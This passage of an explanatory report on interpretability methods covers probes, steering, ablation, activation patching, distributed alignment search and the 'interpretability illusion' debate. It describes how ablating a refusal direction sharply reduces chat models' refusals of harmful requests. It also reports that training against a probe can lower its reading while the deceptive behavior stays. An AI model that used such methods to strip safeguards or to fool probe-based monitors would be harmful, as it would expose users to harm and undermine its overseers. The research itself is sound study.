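# Dormant pathways, self-repair and redundancy in causal tests of value directions

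## Value directions and how they are tested

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute the next word. Each list is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Some concepts correspond to directions in that space, and the further the activations lie along such a direction, the more strongly the concept features in the text. A *value direction* is a direction that tracks something value-related, such as the harmfulness of a request, the honesty of an answer or a moral concern like fairness. The best-known one separates the requests a chat model refuses from those it answers.

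Researchers who find a value direction usually want to know whether it helps produce the model's behavior or merely accompanies it. To find out, they change the activations along the direction and check whether the output changes too. The result can be misleading, because a network can respond to the change in ways that have little to do with how it normally runs.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. The running total at each token's position is the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its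 result back, while the stream itself does no processing.

A layer has two parts. Its *attention heads*, which work in parallel, move information between positions: a head takes something from the residual stream of one token and adds it to that of another. Its *MLP layer* (for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the vector, typically to about four times its length, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and projects the result back down. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the whole step as

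$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention heads have made their additions.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, and the logits are a linear function of it up to a rescaling, we can calculate how much each head or MLP layer added to any logit.

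Much of what researchers know about how these parts interact comes from a small test task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model receives a sentence such as "When Anna and Paul sat down, Paul passed the salt to" and must complete it with the name that appeared only once. Researchers usually measure success as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports an average difference of about 3.5 for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model often used in such studies. That difference makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one.

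### Finding a direction, and what reading it shows

The simplest way to find a value direction is to subtract averages. Take a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activations at one layer and one token position, average each set, and subtract:

$$v = \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{harmful}) - \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{harmless}).$$

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, used only 32 prompts of each kind to find a direction. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, they took the activations at layer 20, at the token just before the reply begins. The other common method is to train a *linear probe*, a classifier that learns a weight vector $w$ whose product with the activation, $w \cdot h$, is high for one kind of prompt and low for the other. Both methods produce a direction, and the projection of any new activation onto it serves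 as a reading.

Both methods pick up whatever differs between the two sets of prompts, whether or not the model uses it. In this report, a direction is a *driver* if its normal variation from one input to the next helps produce the behavior, and a *correlate* if it varies with the behavior but does not help produce it in normal runs. A probe can score perfectly on either. The standard reason, given by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, is that an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations under study and the refusal, so the two vary together without one causing the other. An accurate probe therefore shows that refusal can be decoded from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal.

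Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the features a probe reads overlap with the features the model uses to answer. They gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and took a probe that tracks truth in its activations. They then split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary (here 16,384). They ranked the features twice, once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. The two top-100 lists shared twelve features. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6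 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent.

The large figure is partly a product of the method, since one of the two rankings selects features for their influence on the answer. The 6 percent is more informative because it shows that the features that contributed most to the probe's direction had only a small influence on the answer. Removing them moved the probe's own reading by 24 percent, against 5 percent for the shared features. Earlier work had already found that the probe direction as a whole influences behavior, so these results don't show that it is merely a correlate. But nobody could have told from the probe's weights which part of the direction was responsible for that influence.

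### Steering, ablation and patching

Testing whether a model uses a direction requires an intervention. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues set the pattern by locating the direction a probe had learned, removing it, and measuring the effect on the model's performance. Tiwari and colleagues recount that a probe's accuracy was a poor predictor of how much removing its direction mattered. Researchers now use three basic operations. In the formulas, the direction $v$ has length one and $h$ is the activation at the chosen place.

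*Steering* adds a multiple of the direction:

$$h \to h + \alpha v.$$

The experimenter chooses $\alpha$, which sets the strength. Joad and colleagues, for example, searched for the smallest value that made the model refuse at least 90 percent of harmful prompts without refusing too many benign ones. They chose 100 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.5 for Llama-3-8B, so a value of $\alpha$ means little outside the model it was chosen for.

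*Ablation* removes whatever the activation holds along the direction:

$$h \to h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

Ablating a direction sets the activation's projection onto it to zero. Other versions set the projection to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning in the network. "Ablation" can also mean removing an entire head or layer.

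*Activation patching* runs the model on one input, B, while copying in part of its internal state from a run on another input, A. *Whole-state patching* copies everything at the chosen place. *Subspace patching* copies only the part along one or a few directions, which for a single direction gives

$$h_B \to h_B + \big((h_A - h_B)\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

To compare these interventions, suppose a state has two numbers, where the first is its projection on a harmfulness direction and the second stands for everything else, with $h_B = (3, 1)$ and $h_A = (-2, 5)$. Steering B with $\alpha = 4$ gives $(7, 1)$. Ablation gives $(0, 1)$. Patching the direction from A gives $(-2, 1)$, and patching the whole state gives $(-2, 5)$. Only the last is a state the model has produced at that place. The state $(-2, 1)$ combines two values that each occurred, though perhaps never together, and the steered state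 may have a larger projection on the direction than any prompt would produce.

### What a change in the output shows

If a model refuses one prompt and answers a similar one, researchers can copy part of its state from one run into the other. If copying from the refused run into the answered run makes the model refuse, that part was *sufficient* to cause the refusal. If copying in the opposite direction stops the refusal, that part was *necessary* for it. Steering towards refusal tests sufficiency, and ablation tests necessity.

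Tests of sufficiency and necessity can find different components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that depends on two earlier ones, A and B. If C needs both, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still missing, and vice versa, so a sufficiency test misses both. A necessity test finds them, because breaking either one stops C. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either is enough, so a sufficiency test finds both. A necessity test then misses them, because C still works when only one is broken.

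Joshi and colleagues are stricter about necessity. Saying that a component was necessary for refusing a particular prompt is a claim about what would have happened without it, and its meaning is definite only if one specifies what else stays fixed. They regard testing in both directions as a practical step towards establishing necessity, not as proof of it. They also point out that showing a vector reliably shifts a model towards refusal does not test whether it is the model's own refusal variable. In a pilot study, they compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. In their survey, Barez and colleagues also treat steering as evidence of causal influence but caution that it may work through unintended pathways.

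What else stays fixed also matters for the size of an effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish two quantities. Let $Y$ be the logit of interest, $z'$ the new value of the component $Z$, and $m$ the values that all other components had in the ordinary run. Then

$$\text{total effect} = Y(Z = z') - Y,$$
$$\text{direct effect} = Y(Z = z',\ \text{others} = m) - Y.$$

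The *direct effect* includes only the component's own contribution to the output. The *total effect*, which an ordinary ablation measures, also includes the responses of all later components. If a head adds 2 to the logit of "Anna", removing it has a direct effect of −2. If a later layer relied on that head and now contributes 1 less, the total effect is −3. If later layers instead contribute 1.5 more, the total effect is −0.5, and an experimenter who sees only that number will conclude that the head hardly mattered.

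### Two ways to be wrong

A test of a value direction can mislead in two ways. It can make a direction that only correlates with the output look like a cause, because the intervention changed the output by some means other than the direction's normal role. It can also make a real cause look inert, because removing the direction barely changed the output.

Causal tests of value directions can go wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a missing control. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge (2026)* reports that removing the direction for one moral foundation (a broad category of moral concern, such as care or fairness) from the model OLMo-2 7B damaged continuations about that foundation more than continuations about the others. However, the study did not compare this with removing random directions, and the authors acknowledge that disturbing any stable direction might have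 had some such effect, which a control experiment can check.

Three features of networks are harder to control for. A patch can activate a dormant pathway, a route to the output that normal inputs don't use, and so make a direction that only correlates with the behavior appear to cause it. In self-repair, later components offset part of an ablation within the same run, which reduces the measured effect of a direction that does cause the behavior. In redundancy, two or more routes can each produce the behavior alone, so removing a direction that one of them uses can have no measurable effect.

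A null result from steering is hard to interpret. In *The Truth Was Never Gone (2026)*, a linear readout recovered the truth with perfect accuracy, yet steering along the fitted direction at small doses had no effect in two of the test conditions. The direction may correlate with the truth without affecting the output, it may be one of several routes to the output, or the doses may have been too small. The null result alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

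Whether a direction is a cause of a behavior or only a correlate matters more for editing a model than for monitoring it. A monitor can rely on a correlate as long as the correlation holds, though it may fail without warning on inputs unlike those that produced the direction. If a developer deletes a correlate, sees the harmful behavior stop in testing and ships the model, the behavior's cause may remain and produce it again when the prompts change. Joshi and colleagues cite model edits that revert when someone paraphrases the prompt, and steering vectors that are badly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. Such failures can have other causes, but they are what one would expect from an edit that missed the behavior's cause.

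The problem is even more serious when a developer trains on the direction, because training optimizes whatever the developer measures. If training penalizes a probe's reading, the model can learn to lower the reading without changing the behavior. Results from Tiwari and colleagues suggest this is possible. Removing the features that mattered mainly to the probe shifted its reading by about a quarter but left 94 percent of the answers unchanged.

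The opposite mistake does less harm at first, but it can go uncorrected. An auditor who ablates a direction, sees no change and rules it out has no reason to test it again, even if the direction contributes to the behavior in every ordinary run.

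## The case for trusting a successful intervention

Researchers usually count a successful intervention as good evidence that a model uses a direction, and the argument for doing so is strong. A probe can succeed on a direction that has no effect on the output, because a common cause can make the two correlate. An intervention rules out this explanation. The experimenter sets the projection on the direction to a chosen value, so the earlier layers no longer determine it, and leaves the input and the rest of the state unchanged. If the output then changes, the change along the direction caused it. If nothing later in the network reads the direction, the output will not change, however accurately a probe decodes the direction.

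Networks also suit intervention experiments better than most complicated systems do. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares them to the weather or an economy, where many small variables interact and people understand the whole through a few larger ones. Researchers can measure and set every activation in a network exactly, which they can't do with the small variables of the weather. The weights and activations already account for every output, but people still need a simpler description they can follow and a way to check that it is true of the network rather than merely plausible.

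### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction provides the check. The researcher writes a simple causal model of the task, with a few variables and rules that connect them. For refusal, it might have one internal variable, "the request is harmful", and a rule that the network refuses whenever that variable is true. The researcher then proposes an *alignment*, which specifies the part of the network's state that holds each variable and the activations that correspond to each value.

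The simple model $H$ is an abstraction of the network $L$ if two procedures always give the same result. One is to intervene on the network and translate the outcome into the simple model's terms. The other is to translate first and intervene on the simple model. If $\tau$ is the translation and $I \leftarrow i$ means setting the internal variables $I$ to the values $i$, then for every input $x$ and every intervention,

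$$\tau\big(L_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = H_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

The standard test is an *interchange intervention*, which is activation patching used to test a prediction. We run the network on a base input, but replace the part of its state aligned with one variable with the value that part had on a different input, the source. Suppose the base is a request for a soup recipe and the source is a request for help with a burglary. The simple model predicts that copying the harmfulness variable from source to base will make the network refuse to give the recipe. The network would never refuse the recipe request on its own, so if it refuses after the swap, the alignment has passed a demanding test.

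Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a tiny network why the choice of alignment matters. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. The natural simple model keeps each input in its own variable and then combines them. The network has two hidden units,

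$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ,$$

and answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. It gets all four possible inputs right.

We now align the first input with $h_1$ and copy $h_1$ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1). The simple model then has two ones and predicts "true". In the network, $h_1$ rises from −0.34 to 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94. They add up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and the prediction is wrong.

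The simple model was fine, but the alignment was wrong because each hidden unit mixes both inputs. Rotating the pair of hidden units by −20° separates the inputs, so the first rotated coordinate equals $x_1$ and the second equals $x_2$. If we swap the first rotated coordinate and rotate back, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true" as predicted. A swap can therefore fail merely because the experimenter chose the wrong directions.

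### Distributed alignment search

In the example we knew the angle. In a real network nobody does, and *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which the same paper introduced, learns it from data. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, where some dimensions hold the simple model's variables and the rest hold activity that is irrelevant to the behavior. The procedure has five steps:

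1. Choose a simple causal model, a place in the network (such as one layer at one token) and the number of dimensions $k$ that a variable may occupy.
2. Build a set of training examples. Each contains a base input, a source input, the variable to swap and the output that the simple model predicts after the swap.
3. Run the network on both inputs and multiply each state at the chosen place by a rotation matrix $R$. Copy $k$ of the rotated coordinates from source to base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
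4. Compare the output with the prediction and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to bring them closer. The network's weights and the simple model stay fixed.
5. Repeat over the training set, then count how often the output matches the prediction.

If $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the rows of $R$ for the copied coordinates, $h_B$ is the base state and $h_A$ the source state, the swap amounts to

$$h_B \to h_B + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big((h_A - h_B)\cdot v_i\big)\,v_i.$$

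With $k = 1$, DAS is ordinary subspace patching along a single direction, but it selects that direction because patching it gives the desired output. A difference of averages instead reflects how activations vary between inputs. The original method required researchers to try several values of $k$ by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied DAS to the language model Alpaca, replaced that search with a learned mask that sets how much each rotated coordinate contributes to the swap.

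The final count is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the simple model agree. For swaps with a single source it is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,\,s \,\in\, X} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network's output} = \text{simple model's output}\big],$$

where $b$ and $s$ range over the set of inputs $X$, and the term in brackets counts 1 if the two outputs match after the swap and 0 if they don't. A score of 1 for every variable means, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) puts it, that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. On a balanced task with two answers, chance is 0.5.

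Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that compares two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. Several simple models solve this task perfectly, so the network's answers alone don't show which one it implements. One model computes whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Another stores only the identity of the first object and does the rest of the computation in the last step. In the network's first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for the first model and stayed at about 0.5 for the second. A search limited to groups of whole neurons got no higher than 0.60 even for the correct model. These are the best of three runs, scored on the training swaps, so they may overstate the method's performance somewhat. Still, DAS did not fit the wrong model, as it would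 have if it could fit anything.

They also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which performed the task at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They took this as a check that DAS does not create new behavior from random structure, but the result also shows that a large enough hidden layer contains directions that happen to produce the desired output. Critics have since argued that the effects measured with DAS can be inflated in trained language models, though Wu and colleagues dispute this.

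A second experiment shows that even a perfect score doesn't establish what a subspace represents. The team took BERT, an older language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. They aligned it with a simple model that has one variable for negation and another for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". At layer 9 the IIA was 1.00. They then searched inside the entailment subspace and found a part that held only the identity of the first word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace stored the two words, from which the relation could be worked out, rather than the relation itself. The same search failed in the pair-comparing network, so that network did represent the relation. A direction that passes every test as "harmfulness" might likewise represent something else from which harmfulness follows.

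### The two-sided test on refusal

Researchers who study refusal in chat models usually test a much coarser causal model, in which a larger projection on the direction makes refusal more likely. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, using 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and ablating it sharply reduced refusal of harmful ones. They measured both effects on prompts they had not used to find the direction, and ablation did little damage to the models' other abilities.

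Each of these results rules out an explanation that the others leave open. Ablation might stop refusals simply by breaking the model, since a broken model doesn't refuse coherently either. The ability tests make that unlikely, and the addition result makes it even less likely, because random damage is unlikely to make a model refuse a harmless request. The result on new prompts is evidence that the direction doesn't merely exploit quirks of the prompts used to find it.

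The two-sided success is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose each model's direction from a set of candidates partly for having both effects. That selection explains some of the success, but it did not guarantee that all 13 models would contain such a candidate or that its effects would carry over to new prompts.

It remained unclear whether the direction represented the harmfulness of the request, a decision to refuse, or something else that leads to refusal. Joad and colleagues have since found geometrically distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, but Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, still present the two-sided test of adding and ablating a direction as the way to validate that it causally mediates refusal.

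### Steering along human values

Work from 2026 applies the same reasoning to broader values. Much of it draws on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which arranges the values in a circle. Neighboring values, such as benevolence and universalism, support each other, while opposing values, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict.

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied ten values, including equality, integrity, courage and patriotism. They cite Schwartz but drew their list from several value taxonomies instead of using his ten values. For each value, they collected 800 short explanations of sentences, half about the value and half unrelated, and had GPT-4o score every word from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. They then trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the output of an MLP layer, and steered along the probe's weight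 vector in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

One test gave the models everyday dilemmas with two options. In one dilemma, you have promised to help a friend prepare for a job interview, and your manager asks you to stay for a meeting that could lead to a promotion. Llama-3-8B chose the meeting without steering, but kept the promise when steered towards integrity. Across the dilemmas, the average probability of choosing the option that expressed the value was near 50 percent without steering, fell when the steering strength was negative and rose when it was positive.

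A graded response like this, called a dose-response relationship, is better evidence than one large change. If the direction drives the choice, small steps should have small effects and reversing the sign should reverse the shift. An intervention that merely disrupts the model would not be expected to follow that pattern. The result also carries over to a different kind of text, since the probes learned from abstract explanations and the dilemmas describe concrete situations.

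The starting point was near 50 percent because Zhang and colleagues had removed cases where the model already leaned heavily one way, so the effect applies to choices on which the model was undecided. Steering had no visible effect when they asked the model whether abstract descriptions concerned a value. They suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors, but the model gave nearly all of those descriptions a firm yes or no before steering, which alone could explain the lack of effect.

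The study's controls mostly concern the probes. Each probe responded more strongly to texts about its own value than to texts about the other values, and its readings agreed with ratings from three other language models. The study reports no steering along random directions and no ablation. In nearly all the dilemmas printed as examples, option A expresses the value, so a direction that made the model favor the first option would produce much the same shift. Swapping the options, or steering with a different value's direction, would show whether that explains the result.

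*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) measured what steering towards one value does to others. The study used 20 values from an extended version of Schwartz's theory and about 26,000 questions, each with one value-expressing answer and one neutral answer. The simplest method took 200 examples per value, held out a tenth for testing, and subtracted the average activation on neutral answers from the average on value-expressing ones. Steering Qwen3.5-9B along the resulting directions made it choose the value-expressing answer 11.7 percentage points more often. Accuracy peaked at a steering strength of 15 to 20 and then declined, so the dose-response relationship held only over a limited range.

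People had written most of the value-expressing answers, while a language model had written the neutral ones, so a direction might have captured who wrote the text. To check, the team had one model paraphrase every question and answer, rebuilt the directions, and again compared the similarities between them with the distances on Schwartz's circle. The rank correlation was 0.46 before and after paraphrasing. It was 0.44 with a fresh sample and 0.32 with a sample that favored examples expressing a single value. These controls support the arrangement of the directions, but they do not test whether the gain in accuracy would remain after the same changes.

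The cross-value test addresses that gap better. The researchers steered towards each value and measured the change in all the others, which gave 380 ordered pairs. They then subtracted the average effect of each steering direction and the average responsiveness of each target, which removes most of any general preference for human-written answers. For the four methods that build directions from differences in activations, the remaining effect tended to fall with distance around the circle. The rank correlation between closeness and average effect ranged from 0.33 to 0.83 on Qwen and from 0.43 to 0.99 on Llama-3.1-8B. This is stronger evidence than the gain on the target value, because nobody had selected the directions to affect other values in this pattern.

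Abootorabi and colleagues also tested three methods that train a vector directly to produce the desired answers. On Qwen these raised accuracy by 5.5 to 9.6 points, not far below the 9.4 to 11.7 points of the four activation-based methods. Yet their directions showed no significant match with the circle, and their effects on other values followed the circle's pattern weakly on Qwen and ran against it on Llama. On Llama the trained vectors gained 6.0 to 7.5 points, while three of the activation-based methods gained 17.6 to 19.9 and the fourth gained 6.6. The Qwen results show that one vector can steer a model about as well as another while sharing little of its structure.

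### The assumption that remains

These experiments show that changing an activation changed the output. To conclude that the direction is a driver, we also have to assume that the change affected the output through the model's normal computation. This means that the later layers that responded also respond to this direction in ordinary runs, and in the same way.

This assumption is reasonable when the direction comes from ordinary activations. The projection onto a difference of averages varies between normal inputs by construction, and during training the later layers adapted to the activations that the earlier ones produce. If an experimenter moves the projection only within its normal range, and the output changes as it does between normal inputs, the later layers are probably working as they normally do. Ablation also tests whether the direction is necessary, so the evidence on refusal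 is stronger than the evidence on Schwartz's values, where neither study ablated a direction.

The assumption is riskier when the experimenter selects a direction for its effect on the output, as DAS does. Any direction that yields the right answer counts as a solution, including one that the model doesn't normally use. Neither a dose-response relationship nor success on new prompts rules this out, because a dormant pathway could respond in proportion to steering, and on any prompt. A successful ablation is harder to attribute to a dormant pathway, though removing a direction can also put the model in a state that no ordinary input would produce.

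## The case that patching a direction can create the effect it reports

A subspace patch changes the output only if the two inputs differ along the direction and something later in the network responds to it. A direction that drives the behavior meets both conditions. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction can also meet them by combining two others: one that varies but doesn't affect anything later in the network, and one that doesn't vary but would affect the output if it did. Patching the combination can change the output even though neither component contributes to the behavior in normal runs, an effect they called an interpretability illusion.

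### How the construction works

Let $d$ be a *disconnected direction*, which varies between inputs but which nothing later in the network reads. Let $m$ be a *dormant direction*, which barely varies on normal inputs but would change the output if something moved it. Take both to have length one and to be at right angles, and combine them:

$$v = \frac{d + m}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Now patch along $v$ from a source state $h_A$ into a base state $h_B$. The two states have the same projection on $m$, so their whole difference along $v$ comes from $d$:

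$$(h_A - h_B)\cdot v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(h_A - h_B)\cdot d.$$

The patch adds that amount of $v$ to the base state. Since $v$ is half-and-half $d$ and $m$, the result is

$$h_B \to h_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\big((h_A - h_B)\cdot d\big)\,d + \tfrac{1}{2}\big((h_A - h_B)\cdot d\big)\,m.$$

The term in $d$ has no effect, because nothing reads $d$. The term in $m$ does affect the output, by an amount that depends on how much the inputs differ along $d$. The patch therefore uses variation along the disconnected direction, $d$, to change the activation along the dormant direction, $m$. Patching along either direction alone would leave the output unchanged.

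An equal mix of $d$ and $m$ produces the largest change along $m$. If $v$ is $d\cos\alpha + m\sin\alpha$, patching $v$ changes the activation along $m$ by $\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$ times the difference along $d$, and this factor is largest at 45 degrees. A method such as DAS, which trains for the biggest change in output, should therefore settle on roughly equal parts if it finds such a pair.

A network with three hidden units is enough to show the effect. It takes one number $x$ and computes

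$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3,$$

so its output always equals its input. The first unit holds $x$, but the output ignores it. The second is zero on every input, though the output would respond strongly if it moved. The third carries $x$ through.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The two states are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. If we patch the third unit, the state becomes $(1, 0, 5)$ and the output is correctly 5. If we patch along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the states differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ in that direction, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$. The state becomes $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The output matches the source input even though the third unit still holds the base input. The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so the direction would have perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

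Copying more of the source state removes the effect. If we replace the first two units entirely, the state is $(5, 0, 1)$ and the output stays at 1. We would normally expect a larger patch to do at least as much as a smaller patch inside it, so it is suspicious when patching a direction changes the output but patching all of the units that contain it does not.

### The experiments on GPT-2

Transformers have many disconnected directions inside their MLP layers. The expanded activations there affect the rest of the network only through $W_{\text{out}}$, the matrix that projects them back down. In GPT-2 Small this matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the space, have no effect on anything later.

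Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the IOI task. Earlier research had traced how GPT-2 Small solves it. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal into the residual stream that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. "Name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 read this signal, attend to the other name and copy it to the output. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups and seemed to contribute almost nothing.

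The team used DAS to learn one direction for name order in the hidden activations of that MLP layer and another in the residual stream just after it, both at the last token. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, using names, objects, places and a sentence template that were not in the training set. They measured the percentage decrease in the logit difference. A decrease of 0 percent means the patch has no effect on average, and a decrease above 100 percent means the wrong name tends to get the higher logit.

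They also split each learned direction into a connected part, which later components read, and a disconnected remainder, then patched along only the connected part. For the MLP layer, $W_{\text{out}}$ determines the split exactly. In the residual stream, every direction can affect some later layer, so they used the 192 dimensions that three name mover heads read to define the connected part.

| Patch | MLP layer: decrease | MLP layer: answers flipped | Residual stream: decrease | Residual stream: answers flipped |
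|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole state | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the MLP layer, patching the learned direction had a sizable effect. Patching only its connected part had less than a third of that effect, and patching the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The connected and disconnected parts of the MLP direction had lengths of about 0.75 and 0.65, close to the 0.71 that the equal mix predicts for each. If the logit difference is proportional to the push and both direction patches used directions of length one, these figures imply that the disconnected part supplied about five sixths of the push.

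Two further results support the same conclusion without relying on the split. In normal runs, the MLP layer's output along the direction that most affects the name mover heads depended only weakly on name order. After the patch, this dependence was strong, so the patch made the layer send a signal it does not normally send. The team also gave a copy of the MLP layer random weights, trained a direction on the copy's activations, and added the change that patching produced to the real layer's output. That direction reduced the logit difference more than the original one. A layer with random weights has learned nothing about names, so the effect must depend mainly on the layer's position in the model.

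This fits their argument for expecting such directions throughout a network. Suppose one component writes a feature into the residual stream and a later one reads it, with an uninvolved MLP layer in between. The MLP layer takes its input from the same stream, so its hidden activations will usually vary with the feature, including along disconnected directions, which $W_{\text{out}}$ discards. $W_{\text{out}}$ can also write in any direction of the residual stream, including the one the later component reads, which gives a dormant direction. The most doubtful step is that the variation survives the layer's nonlinear function, but in GPT-2 Small the geometry of the activations before that function predicted the geometry of their disconnected part after it with an $r^2$ of about 0.8 or more in every layer but the first.

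Learning 100 dimensions instead of one did not help, and the MLP patch still reduced the logit difference by 62 percent. When the team patched the connected and disconnected parts at the same time but as separate components, so that variation in one could no longer change the other, the reduction fell to 17 percent. The same change left the effect in the residual stream intact.

The residual-stream direction also passed checks that did not depend on the change in output. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most shifts the name mover heads' attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Only the heads that earlier research had identified as the source of the signal wrote to it differently depending on name order. DAS can therefore find a direction that the model uses, and the researchers recommend running it in the residual stream, through which everything computed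 so far at a token has to pass. They also recommend tracing which components write to a direction and which read it, rather than relying on the change in output.

### What a successful edit shows about where a fact is stored

The same construction explains a puzzle about editing facts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that makes a small change to one MLP layer's $W_{\text{out}}$ so that the model gives a new answer, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Hase and colleagues then found that these edits succeed even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

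Makelov and colleagues trained a separate DAS direction for each of 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters. They patched from the last token of one subject, such as "Colosseum", into the last token of the other, such as "Eiffel Tower". The patches often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they kept only the connected part of the direction. Patching the whole MLP layer also hardly changed the relative scores of the two answers.

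Each of these patches has an equivalent edit. ROME replaces $W_{\text{out}}$ with $W_{\text{out}} + ab^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors, which changes the layer's output on a state $h$ by $(b\cdot h)\,a$. A patch along $v$ changes the output by

$$\big((h_A - h_B)\cdot v\big)\,W_{\text{out}}v.$$

If we set $a$ equal to this expression and choose any $b$ with $b \cdot h_B = 1$, the edit and the patch give the same output at that token. The edit changes the weights permanently, so it also affects all other tokens, but the model's answers hardly differed. So wherever DAS finds a dormant pathway for a fact, there is also an edit that works.

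The reverse match is looser. In layers 20 to 35 of the model's 48, the team could approximate real ROME edits with an intervention that removes the projection on a direction whose length they fitted. When they dropped the disconnected part of that direction, the approximation failed almost completely.

ROME can still be a good editing method, because an edit is supposed to change the model and may use any pathway that works. But a successful edit to a layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there. The same applies to values. A developer who makes a model more honest by changing one layer has learned that the layer *can* influence honesty, but not that the model's honesty was located there before the change.

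### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions will be common but reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed DAS, and Geiger also co-authored the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

Wu and colleagues begin with the three-unit network, where everyone had treated the third unit as the genuine carrier of the input. The output depends on the hidden state only along $(0, 2, 1)$, which is not parallel to the third unit's direction, $(0, 0, 1)$. That direction therefore has a connected part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$. They patch along the connected part, again with a base of 1 and a source of 5. The states differ by $(4, 0, 4)$, which gives a projection of 0.8, so the patch adds $(0, 0.32, 0.16)$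 and the output rises to only 1.8. The genuine direction loses 80 percent of its effect, so the test would reject it too.

This figure depends on whether the connected part is rescaled. Its length is less than one, but the usual patching formula, which Makelov and colleagues also use, assumes a direction of length one. According to a footnote in the reply, their code does rescale the parts, and doing so would make the gap larger. Direct calculation shows that it makes the gap smaller. Rescaled to length one, the connected part is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$. The patch then adds $(0, 1.6, 0.8)$, and the output rises by 4, to 5.

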